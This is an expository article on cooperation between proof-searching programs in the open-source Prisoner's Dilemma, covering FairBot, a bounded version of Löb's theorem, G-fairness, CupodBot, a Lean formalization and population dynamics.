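# Cooperation between programs that search for proofs of limited length

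## FairBot, and what a limit on proof length changes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), the mathematician Andrew Critch uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
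|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

In this version of the game, each player submits a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs either "cooperate" or "defect", so its choice can depend on what the other program is going to do. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of such programs where neither player gains by submitting a different one. The literature calls a program that always defects DefectBot and one that always cooperates CooperateBot. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, but the interesting equilibria are the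 ones in which both programs cooperate. A good way to get one is to have each program search for a proof that the other will cooperate. If there is no limit on the length of the proofs, a theorem of logic guarantees that both will cooperate. Real programs can only search for proofs of limited length, and it is much less obvious what they will do.

### Copying and simulating

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the text of its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and credit versions of it to Howard and to McAfee, well before Tennenholtz rediscovered it.

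But the match has to be exact. Two programs that differ only in a variable name defect against each other, even though they do the same thing in every respect that matters. Oesterheld, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), calls the equilibrium "brittle" for this reason. A programmer can add a list of other acceptable texts, but must then think of every worthwhile partner in advance, because the program can't work out for itself which others to cooperate with.

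Another idea is to run the opponent's program and do whatever it does. This is fine against DefectBot. But let X and Y both be programs of this kind. To learn what Y does, X runs Y on X's code. The first thing Y does is run X on Y's code, which starts another run of Y, and so on. No run ever finishes, so neither program outputs anything. (Oesterheld has since found a form of mutual simulation that does reach cooperation. The plain version does not.)

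### FairBot with unlimited proofs

A proof can establish what a program will output, even if the program is never run to the end. Let S be a proof system, either Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. S can express statements about programs as statements about numbers, so it can prove sentences such as "program Y cooperates when its input is the code of X".

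The program FairBot cooperates if S proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. This definition can refer to FairBot's own code because a standard trick lets a program contain a description of its own text.

FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if S proves that the opponent cooperates, and if S is sound, whatever it proves is true. So FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. It does cooperate with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3. A more elaborate program called PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

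What does FairBot do against another FairBot? Mutual cooperation looks consistent, but so does mutual defection: neither finds a proof, so neither cooperates, so there was nothing to prove. The tool that decides between them is Löb's theorem. Write □p for the sentence of S saying that p has a proof. The theorem states:

> If S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

The premise □p → p says only that if p has a proof, then p is true. Anybody who trusts S believes this for every p, but S cannot prove it in general. By Löb's theorem, S proves □p → p only for those sentences p that it also proves. If p is a contradiction, □p → p amounts to the claim that S is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a consistent S cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

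Suppose two FairBots were written independently and have different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues prove in five lines that both cooperate.

1. S proves □A → B and □B → A. This is just the definition of the two programs: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. S proves (□A and □B) → (A and B), by putting the two halves of line 1 together.
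3. S proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. S proves □(A and B) → (A and B), by chaining line 3 to line 2.
5. S proves A and B, by Löb's theorem applied to line 4.

So there is a proof that each program cooperates, and both programs cooperate because of it. The derivation does not rely on any similarity between the two programs' texts, which is the advantage over CliqueBot.

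The same reasoning with the roles reversed does not prove that they defect. LaVictoire, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the June 2013 forum post that announced the paper, attributes this to an asymmetry in what the programs look for. They cooperate if they find a proof of cooperation, and defect only if no such proof exists. S cannot prove that no such proof exists without also proving its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including "FairBot cooperates".

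The pair is also a program equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains in an appendix. Two FairBots earn 2 each, and neither player can do better by submitting a different program. If the new program defects against FairBot, FairBot defects too and the player gets 1. If it cooperates, the player gets at most 2.

### Putting a limit on the search

FairBot as defined above is not a program, as Critch complained in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary sentence, whether S proves it. A machine that checked the possible proofs one by one would stop if it found the right one, but if there were none it would run forever and never reach the instruction to defect.

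The obvious repair is to limit the search to proofs of at most k written symbols. The notation □_k p stands for the sentence of S saying that p has a proof of at most k symbols. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the same program DUPOC(k), for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Their version goes through every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a proof that the opponent cooperates. This search is extremely slow, but it always ends because there are only finitely many such strings.

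FairBot_k is still unexploitable, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will cooperate. But the budget limits which true facts it can prove. Critch and colleagues give the example of proving that DefectBot defects. The proof cannot be written in ten characters, but it fits easily within a billion, or around 200 thousand pages, and they reckon that a hardworking undergraduate could write it out in full by hand. Similarly, FairBot_k with a budget of ten characters defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot is that short.

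When FairBot_k plays against a copy of itself, most people expect both programs to defect, even if k is very large. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to say that one program proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. Since an endless proof can't fit into k symbols, they expect both searches to fail.

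Critch reported in 2016 that everyone he asked had at first given either the wrong answer or an invalid argument. He and his co-authors later put the question to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, allowing around five minutes for discussion in small groups. About 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. This was an informal poll and not a controlled survey, but the majority was large enough to show which answer people find intuitive. The most common reason was the regress. Some people instead noticed that both outcomes look consistent, inferred that no proof could favour either, and concluded that the program must defect by default.

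The people who guessed "defect" were wrong, at least for large k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and it implies that the two programs cooperate. But the five-line proof above does fail once proof length is limited, so those people had not overlooked an easy argument.

### Where the unlimited proof breaks

Critch's example in the blog post is a FairBot with a budget of 10^100 symbols. Let k be that number, and let p be the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". From the code of the program, S can prove

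> □_k p → p,

that is, if p has a *short* proof, then p is true. Löb's theorem has a different premise:

> □p → p,

which says the same about a proof of *any* length. The second statement is stronger, since it also covers proofs of more than 10^100 symbols, and the code gives no reason to believe it for those. If the shortest proof of p had 10^100 + 1 symbols, the program would miss it and defect.

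This could never happen if S is sound, because p would be false and yet have a proof. But S cannot prove its own soundness, so this argument cannot be carried out within S. There is also little hope of deriving the stronger premise, □p → p, another way. By Löb's theorem, S proves □p → p only if it proves p, and whether it proves p is the original question.

It is possible to say which line of the five gives way. With budgets, line 1 becomes □_k A → B and □_k B → A. Line 3 now has a small cost: turning a proof of "A and B" into a proof of A alone takes some extra symbols, say c of them. So lines 1 to 4 still go through, in the form

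> □_{k−c}(A and B) → (A and B).

Line 5 is the one that fails, because Löb's theorem does not accept a premise about short proofs only.

No theorem could derive p from that premise for every k. With a budget of ten symbols, the sentence □_10 p → p, where p is now about the program with that budget, is true and S can prove it. But no proof of p fits into ten symbols, so the program defects against its copy and p is false. Any replacement for Löb's theorem therefore has to depend on the size of k and account for how many symbols each step of the reasoning takes.

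### What people believed before there was a proof

The idea included a limit on proof length from early on. In the LessWrong post *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), the user cousin_it posed a puzzle about two programs that have access to their own and each other's source code and check all proofs up to an enormous but finite size (3^^^^3, in a notation for very large numbers). The two programs may have different limits and different proof systems. Each cooperates if it proves that both will give the same output, so they are not quite FairBots, but the puzzle relies on the same logic, and LaVictoire treats the post as the origin of FairBot.

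cousin_it offered a proof that they cooperate and called it tentative, after four days of studying the subject. A reader asked the right question straight away: was there an argument that the lengths of the intermediate proofs stay below the overall limit? "Only a very rough one, I'm afraid," cousin_it replied. In the same discussion cousin_it guessed that the programs would need a proof of length 10,000 or so, which for a search by brute force means trying about 2^10,000 candidates.

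By 2013 the tone was more confident. LaVictoire's announcement describes FairBot with a fixed limit on proof length and credits the cooperation to "a bounded version of Löb's Theorem". The paper itself mostly sets no limit on proof length, on the grounds that proofs about algorithms that call on each other are untidy and depend on delicate bounds. In the January 2014 text, Barasz and colleagues defend this choice by asserting that "variants of Löb's Theorem for bounded proof lengths are well-known among logicians", and that with the right parameters all their theorems hold for programs that limit proof length. They neither prove this nor cite a proof. According to a 2021 note on the paper's abstract page, bounded analogues had yet to be proved.

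In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that a number of people told him they expected programs with limits to cooperate, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was a little suspicious, since claims that nobody has written up are sometimes hard to write up because they are false. He knew of work by the logician Pavel Pudlák on how long a proof of consistency has to be when the consistency claim covers only proofs up to a given length. It did not quite apply, because the programs in question often refer to the lengths of the proofs being written about them. Otherwise, he thought, he could have cited it for a fairly quick proof. Critch's 2016 paper therefore treats the case of limited proofs as a question that earlier work left open, and answers it for FairBot_k.

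The 2021 note is therefore too pessimistic about FairBot, since Critch had already settled that case. It seems about right for the other programs in the 2014 paper. In 2022, Critch and colleagues wrote that they were still unsure whether existing results in logic are enough to give limited versions of all of them, though they thought the line of work highly promising.

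## Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

The code of FairBot_k contains the budget k as a number, so any sentence about the program has to include k. Written in binary, k has only about lg k digits, where lg is the logarithm to base 2, which is far fewer than k itself. A million, for example, has 20 binary digits.

Now suppose that S has a single proof, N symbols long, that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy for *every* k above some threshold. We can extend this to a proof for one particular k by adding a line that substitutes the number, which takes about lg k symbols plus some fixed overhead. Since N is the same for every k, the whole proof fits easily within the length limit once k is large.

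We still need to show that S has the general proof. Critch (2016) derived this from a new version of Löb's theorem and published the result in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

### The theorem

Let p(k) be a formula about an unspecified number k, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy". Let f(k) be a limit on proof length that a program can compute from k. The theorem is:

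> If S proves "for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)", then S proves "for all k > K, p(k)", for some threshold K.

The limit f(k) must grow faster than E(O(lg k)). Here O(lg k) stands for any quantity that stays below some constant times lg k, and E is the *proof expansion function*. Roughly, if a proof has n symbols, S needs at most E(n) symbols to prove that the proof exists.

Unlike in the ordinary Löb's theorem, the premise here is only about short proofs, but the conclusion covers only large k. S must prove the premise as a single sentence about all k. Proving each case separately is not enough, because the proofs for different k might have nothing in common. The theorem still applies if the premise fails for a few small k, since one can set f(k) to 0 for those. The premise then holds trivially, because no proof has length 0.

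### What the proof system has to do, and what it costs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* measures the length of a proof in symbols rather than lines, because even a three-line proof can be too long for any computer to store. The argument relies on S being able to do a few things, each of which takes some number of symbols.

Writing a number k in S must take only O(lg k) symbols. Textbook Peano Arithmetic doesn't meet this requirement, because it writes 5 as "the next number after" applied five times to 0. Writing k alone would then use up the proof's whole length limit. Critch therefore lets S use binary. S can also introduce abbreviations, so that a long number or formula appears in full only once in a proof.

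**Combining proofs.** If p → q has a proof of a symbols and p has a proof of b symbols, then q has a proof of a + b + c symbols. The constant c does not depend on p or q.

**Specialising.** If "for all k, φ(k)" has a proof of N symbols, then for each particular k, φ(k) has a proof of C + 2N + lg k symbols, where C is another constant. The second N is more than enough to cover an abbreviation. Since N does not depend on k, the total is O(lg k).

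**Proving that a proof exists.** If φ has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove □_n φ in at most E(n) symbols. Logicians call this *necessitation*. One such proof encodes the original proof as a number and verifies its lines one by one.

The theorem also needs S to prove a general statement about this last ability:

> □_n φ → □_{E(n)} □_n φ.

This is *inner necessitation*, the most demanding of the premises. Ordinary necessitation starts with an actual proof of φ, which can be encoded and checked. Here φ may have no proof, and S must still prove that if φ had a proof of n symbols, there would also be a proof of at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists.

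### The derivation

The derivation uses two intermediate lengths, g(k) and h(k). g(k) must grow faster than lg k, h(k) faster than E(g(k)), and f(k) faster than h(k). For FairBot_k, the limit f(k) is k. If E is linear, g(k) = (lg k)² and h(k) = (lg k)³ meet these conditions. For example, when k = 2^1000, lg k is a thousand, g(k) is a million and h(k) is a billion, while k has 302 digits.

Next comes a formula ψ(k) that refers to itself. S proves, for all k,

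> ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)).

So ψ(k) amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem uses a similar sentence without the length limit. The diagonal lemma, the standard result for constructing such sentences, produces one sentence at a time. Critch extends it to formulas with an open variable, so that one ψ works for every k.

The rest of the argument takes place inside S, with k as a variable.

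1. The equivalence above has a proof of fixed length. Specialising it to a given k yields a proof of ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) in O(lg k) symbols.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Combining it with the proof from step 1 gives a proof of □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), in g(k) + O(lg k) symbols.
3. Suppose also that □_{g(k)} ψ(k) has a proof of at most h(k) symbols. Combining again gives a proof of p(k), in g(k) + h(k) + O(lg k) symbols. For large k this is less than f(k).
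4. The premise of the theorem now applies, because p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. So p(k) holds under the two suppositions.
5. The supposition in step 3 follows from the one in step 2. By inner necessitation, if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) has a proof of at most E(g(k)) symbols, and for large k this is less than h(k). So S proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), with no further supposition.
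6. That is the right-hand side of the equivalence that defines ψ(k). So S proves ψ(k) for all large k, in one proof of some fixed length N.
7. Specialising that proof gives a proof of ψ(k) for each large k in O(lg k) symbols, which is eventually less than g(k). By necessitation S can prove this too, so S proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k) for all large k.
8. Steps 5 and 7 together give p(k) for all large k.

The size of k matters in steps 3, 5 and 7, where one length has to fit inside another. All three fit once k is greater than the threshold K.

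Because the reasoning takes place inside S, S has to prove the inequality in each of these steps for all large k at once, even if the inequality is true. The preprint leaves a small gap here. It assumes that S can compute the functions involved, which guarantees the right answer for each k separately, but a system can have that ability without being able to prove the general inequality. This seems to be the "internal domination" that Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks mathematicians to establish for a specific system. The gap is unlikely to affect FairBot_k, since with f(k) = k one can choose simple functions such as powers of lg k, and Peano Arithmetic can easily prove the inequalities between them.

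### FairBot_k against its copy

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. The code of FairBot_k is the same for every k except for the number k. So S can prove □_k p(k) → p(k) for all k at once, not just for a single budget such as 10^100, and this is the premise of the theorem. The theorem then implies that S proves p(k) for every k above the threshold. If S is sound, the two programs cooperate for each such k.

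Specialised to one large k, the general proof also fits into the budget, as it must, because FairBot_k cooperates only after finding it.

The regress argument fails because the proof that FairBot_k finds uses only one fact about the search, which is that the program will cooperate if a short enough proof exists. The self-referring formula ψ lets the proof derive cooperation from this fact without an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The proof also doesn't have to describe the search step by step, which would take far more than k symbols.

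The derivation doesn't use the payoffs, so the benefits of cooperation don't explain why the programs cooperate. Critch notes that some of the people he polled guessed the right outcome for the invalid reason that cooperation is better for the programs.

### How fast E grows

For FairBot_k, the argument requires E(O(lg k)) to grow more slowly than k. An exponential E would grow too fast. If E(n) were 2^n, then E(lg k) would equal k, leaving no room for g(k) and h(k). Any polynomial E is slow enough, because every fixed power of lg k grows more slowly than k.

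Critch argued that linear growth is a reasonable expectation for real theorem provers. Some ways of encoding sequences and formulas as numbers lengthen them by at most a constant factor. Checking a step of a proof mostly means comparing strings of symbols, and if the encoding records which earlier lines the step uses, this takes time proportional to the length of the lines. Critch did not prove this estimate for any particular system. It also covers only the time a computer needs to check a proof, whereas a proof *in S* that the check succeeds has to describe the computation in the language of arithmetic, which could take more symbols than the computation has steps.

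In 2022, Critch, Dennis and Russell still listed linear growth as an assumption about S. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) replaced the assumption with a theorem for one concrete system, Peano Arithmetic with binary numerals and two extra constants that stand for "cooperate" and "defect". The paper proved inner necessitation for this system with a polynomial bound of degree 16. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that this proof exists, and the length of the second proof grows no faster than n^16.

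This is much weaker than linear growth, but it is enough because the derivation applies inner necessitation only to proofs of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols, and g(k) can be a small power of lg k. In the example with k = 2^1000, g(k) was a million. Its sixteenth power is 10^96, far below the budget of about 10^301.

The weaker bound does matter for programs that take k as their parameter but search only f(k) symbols, which the theorem allows. With a linear E, f(k) could be as small as (lg k)², but with the bound of degree 16 it has to grow faster than (lg k)^16.

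The high degree may partly reflect how Duclaux and colleagues measure proofs. A proof in their system is a tree in which each node carries a set of formulas, and its length is the total number of symbols across all nodes. The system has no abbreviations, so a long formula that appears at a hundred nodes counts a hundred times. In Critch's system, an abbreviation would shorten the repeats.

### The Lean formalization

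Duclaux and colleagues wrote all of this in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A Lean library by Berns already covered the 2014 programs with proofs of unlimited length, but it did not represent proof length. The new formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months.

| Part of the formalization | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
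| The system S, and the bounded Löb theorem on the assumption of inner necessitation | 23,000 |
| Proof of inner necessitation | 96,000 |
| Outcomes for pairs of programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with only partial information about their opponent | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

The first part already proved that FairBot_k cooperates with itself, assuming inner necessitation. Proving inner necessitation then took more than four times as many lines as the first part, and 60% of the whole. The preprint dealt with the size of E in a paragraph. Critch correctly expected E to grow slowly enough, but proving this in full is by far the largest part of the work.

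AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, while the human authors designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. Lean's kernel, the part of the software that checks proofs, verifies every step, so the correctness of the proofs doesn't depend on who wrote them. Every proof in the formalization is complete, and the formalization adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

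The kernel does not check whether the definitions mean what they should. If the definition of proof length were wrong, Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The paper therefore lists ten definitions that a reader has to trust. They include the language and axioms of S, the length of a proof, the formula for □_k, the encoding of programs as numbers, and the rule for what a program plays against an opponent. A reader can check these definitions and skip the other hundred thousand lines or so. The formalization also relies on Foundation, an existing Lean library for mathematical logic.

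### How large is "sufficiently large"?

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. With the bound of degree 16, it guarantees little for small budgets. The derivation needs E(g(k)) to be less than k, and g(k) has to be larger than lg k, so, ignoring constants, (lg k)^16 has to be less than k.

| Budget k | (lg k)^16 | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^64 | 2^96 | No |
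| 2^256 | 2^128 | Yes |

The two are equal at a budget of around 2^108 symbols, or about 3 × 10^32. No computer could store a proof of that length, let alone search through all the candidates.

The constants could make this much worse. The length g(k) must be large enough for a proof of ψ(k), which contains the N-symbol general proof from step 6. So the bound on E(g(k)) is at least N^16. If N were ten million, N^16 would be 10^112, and the guarantee would not cover the budget of 10^100 in Critch's example.

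FairBot_k may still cooperate with its copy when k is 2^64, because the figures come from an upper bound on E. If E is linear with a modest constant, the same calculation compares a small multiple of 64 with 2^64, and N becomes the main obstacle. The true threshold could then be in the thousands or millions of symbols.

FairBot_k defects if its budget k is less than the length of the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy", because in the system of Duclaux and colleagues a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. The theorem doesn't determine the outcome for budgets between that length and the threshold. It doesn't rule out that the programs cooperate at one budget and defect at a slightly larger one, since p(k) is a different sentence for each k.

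The only published estimate of the threshold seems to be cousin_it's guess of about 10,000 symbols. The Lean formalization does not provide another. To show that S proves the premise about FairBot_k, Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem, by which S proves any sentence that is true in every structure satisfying its axioms. This shows that a proof exists but does not produce one whose symbols could be counted.

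Levine mentions the formalization and still lists the threshold as an open problem. For the ordinary Löb's theorem, the general problem is how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require if S proves □P → P in k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". Levine also suggests that an experiment could come first, running the bounded search on two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this with increasingly long programs would show how quickly the threshold grows with code length.

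## Cooperation between programs that are not identical

The result for FairBot_k covers a program that plays against its own copy. CliqueBot also cooperates with its own copy, without searching for proofs. The reason to search for proofs is to cooperate with programs that other people wrote, which have different code and possibly a different budget. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) defines a property called G-fairness and proves, in a second theorem, that any two programs with this property cooperate once their budgets are large enough.

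### G-fairness

A sentence about an opponent has to contain the opponent's code or some description of it. Suppose a program searches for proofs of up to 5,000 symbols and its opponent's code has 10,000. The program may then be unable to state "my opponent cooperates with me" within the limit, so it can't prove it and defects, even if it is easy to see that the opponent cooperates. To prevent this, the limit has to grow with the length of the opponent's code.

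Let G be an increasing function, and let ℓ be the length of the opponent's code. A program A_k with budget k is *G-fair* if S proves, for every k and every opponent,

> □_{k+G(ℓ)} (the opponent cooperates with A_k) → A_k cooperates with the opponent.

So the program must cooperate whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof that fits into k plus an allowance of G(ℓ).

FairBot_k is not G-fair, because it searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, but adding the allowance to its budget makes it G-fair. CooperateBot is G-fair because it always cooperates, so a G-fair program can be exploitable. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is very easy to prove.

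Critch and colleagues describe the property as rewarding *legible* cooperation. An opponent gets no reward if its code is so tangled that nobody can prove anything about it within the budget, even if it would have cooperated.

### The theorem for two different programs

Let f be a function that grows faster than E(O(lg k)) and more slowly than k, and suppose that G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(2^ℓ) for every ℓ. The theorem is:

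> If A and B are G-fair, then there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all budgets m and n greater than r.

The budgets m and n can differ, and A and B can have nothing in common except G-fairness. The threshold r depends on A and B.

The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to a sentence about many matches at once. Let p(k) be "for all m and n greater than k, A_m and B_n cooperate with each other".

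1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols.
2. Specialising a proof to a particular number roughly doubles its length and adds the digits of the number. Specialising to m and then to n therefore gives a proof that A_m and B_n cooperate, in 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n symbols plus a constant.
3. B_n searches n + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of A_m's code. That code contains the number m, so ℓ is at least lg m, and G(ℓ) is greater than 6f(m). Since m is greater than k, 4f(k) is at most 4f(m). For large m, 2 lg m is at most 2f(m). These two terms use up the 6f(m), and n easily covers lg n and the constant. So B_n finds the proof and cooperates.
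4. A_m also finds the proof, by a similar count.
5. So S proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem, S proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. One such k is enough, because p(k) already covers every pair of larger budgets.

For example, suppose E is linear and take f(k) = (lg k)². Then f(2^ℓ) = ℓ², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² satisfies the condition. An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code gets an allowance of 7 million symbols, and one with a million symbols gets 7 trillion. If we know only the degree-16 bound on E that Duclaux and colleagues proved, we can take f(k) = (lg k)^17, and the allowance for 1,000 symbols of code is 7 × 10^51. The theorem still holds, but no computer could use an allowance of that size.

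The allowance matters most when one budget is vastly larger than the other, because writing down n could then take more than m symbols. If the budgets are roughly similar, the terms in step 2 fit within m and n without the allowance, because f grows more slowly than k. So two plain FairBots with somewhat different large budgets should also cooperate.

### Could FairBot_k defect at the last moment?

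Once FairBot_k has found its proof, its opponent is certain to cooperate. Defecting would then seem to raise FairBot_k's payoff from 2 to 3, so cooperating looks irrational.

Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, seems to support this objection. Each program chooses without waiting for the other, so FairBot_k's output does not cause its opponent's output, and defecting looks better whatever the opponent does.

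A program that defects after finding the proof has different code from FairBot_k, and the opponent reads that code. The altered program defects whether or not it finds a proof, so it behaves exactly like DefectBot. If S is sound, S cannot prove that it cooperates. A FairBot_k playing against it would therefore defect, and the player who made the alteration would get 1 instead of 2.

The player's choice of program causally affects what the opponent does, although the program's output does not. So even a player who follows causal decision theory should submit FairBot_k if the other player is submitting it. The objection depends on changing the program's action while its code and the opponent's response stay the same, and no player can submit a program like that.

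### Trying to prove the wrong thing

The program CupodBot(k) reverses FairBot_k. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent *defects* against it. If it finds one it defects, and otherwise it cooperates. ("Cupod" stands for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection".)

Critch and colleagues showed that for large k, CupodBot(k) defects against its own copy. This is surprising because it seems the nicer of the two programs, since it cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. The proof is the one for FairBot_k with the two actions exchanged. In a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld explains this by relabelling the actions A and B. Two programs that output A if they can prove that the other outputs A, and B otherwise, will both output A. The logic is the same whether or not A is the good action,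 so the programmer has to make sure that the programs try to prove the good outcome.

A related program, DIMCID(k), defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program. This contradicts Critch and colleagues' statement that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems right because the sentence DIMCID(k) tries to prove looks false for that opponent. To see why it defects, suppose there is a short proof that it does. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first half is false. DIMCID(k) finds this proof and defects. Since a short proof that it defects would make it defect, the bounded Löb theorem implies that it does defect, whatever its opponent.

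### FairBot_k against CupodBot(k)

The theorem on G-fair programs doesn't cover CupodBot(k). Critch and colleagues left the outcome of CupodBot(k) against FairBot_k as an open problem, but conjectured that FairBot_k defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

The symmetry between the two programs does not prove that FairBot_k defects and the other program cooperates. Critch and colleagues pointed out that although the programs mirror each other, the proof system they both use might not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" alike. If it did, the programs should take opposite actions, and FairBot_k would have to be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector.

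Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by choosing a proof system, S, in which exchanging the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. S has an axiom saying that one of these constants is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which, and it includes this axiom in both orders. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic don't mention the constants, so the exchange leaves them unchanged.

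The exchange must also change the names of programs. If a sentence referred to FairBot_k by a plain code number, exchanging the constants would leave that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore construct names that contain the action constants, so that the exchange swaps the names of FairBot_k and CupodBot(k).

Now consider what each program tries to prove.

- FairBot_k: "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot_k".
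- CupodBot(k): "FairBot_k defects against CupodBot(k)".

Swapping "cooperates" and "defects" turns each program's target sentence into the other's, so either both sentences have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does. If both did, FairBot_k would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect, the opposite of what S had proved. This can't happen if S is sound, so both searches fail and each program takes its default action. FairBot_k defects and gets 3 under Critch's payoffs, while CupodBot(k) cooperates and gets 0.

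This holds for every k because the argument doesn't require any proof to fit within the length limit. Both sentences are true, and S can prove them by checking every string of up to k symbols, but these proofs are longer than k symbols.

The result depends on S treating the two actions alike. The exchanged proof need not have exactly the same length, because even if it were somewhat longer, a successful search by either program would still give a proof of something false. But in a system that defines "cooperate" as 0 and "defect" as 1, exchanging the actions need not turn proofs into proofs, so the argument doesn't apply. Critch and colleagues allowed any extension of Peano Arithmetic that meets a few efficiency conditions, so their conjecture remains open for systems like this one. FairBot_k can't be exploited in any sound system, but in these systems the argument doesn't exclude mutual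 cooperation or mutual defection.

### Which programs survive in a population

Critch and colleagues also asked when a population containing FairBots will evolve until all its members reward legible cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues studied one population of eight programs. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k and CupodBot(k), and the other four run their opponent's code against simple test programs.

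| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Runs its opponent against CooperateBot and takes the same action |
| DBot | Runs its opponent against DefectBot and takes the opposite action |
| OBot | Cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |

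If two programs both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows if it gets more than the average and shrinks if it gets less. Biologists and economists call this rule *replicator dynamics*.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random. All of them reached full cooperation, and FairBot_k survived in every one. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived alongside it in 955 runs, and it was the only survivor in 8.

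They also computed every equilibrium of the game in which both players choose among these eight programs, possibly at random. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose FairBot_k with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

The figure of 1/9 comes from two programs, DefectBot and OBot, that players would switch to if they earned more than 2 on average. DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and nothing against FairBot_k or TitForTatBot, so CooperateBot can have a probability of at most 2/3. OBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and nothing against FairBot_k. With CooperateBot at 2/3, TitForTatBot can therefore have a probability of at most 2/9, and the remaining 1/9 has to be FairBot_k.

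Two of the matches, FairBot_k against DBot and against EBot, depend on an open question about proof length. For their main results, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the proof FairBot_k needs in these matches exceeds its length limit, so it defects while the other program cooperates. They then repeated the study assuming that the proof fits, in which case both programs cooperate. In the repeated study, 95.9% of the populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still at full defection when the simulation ended.

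The share also depends somewhat on which programs are included. Under the original assumption, adding two hostile programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except FairBot_k, lowered the share from 100% to 97.5%. Adding two more proof-searching programs brought it back to 100%.

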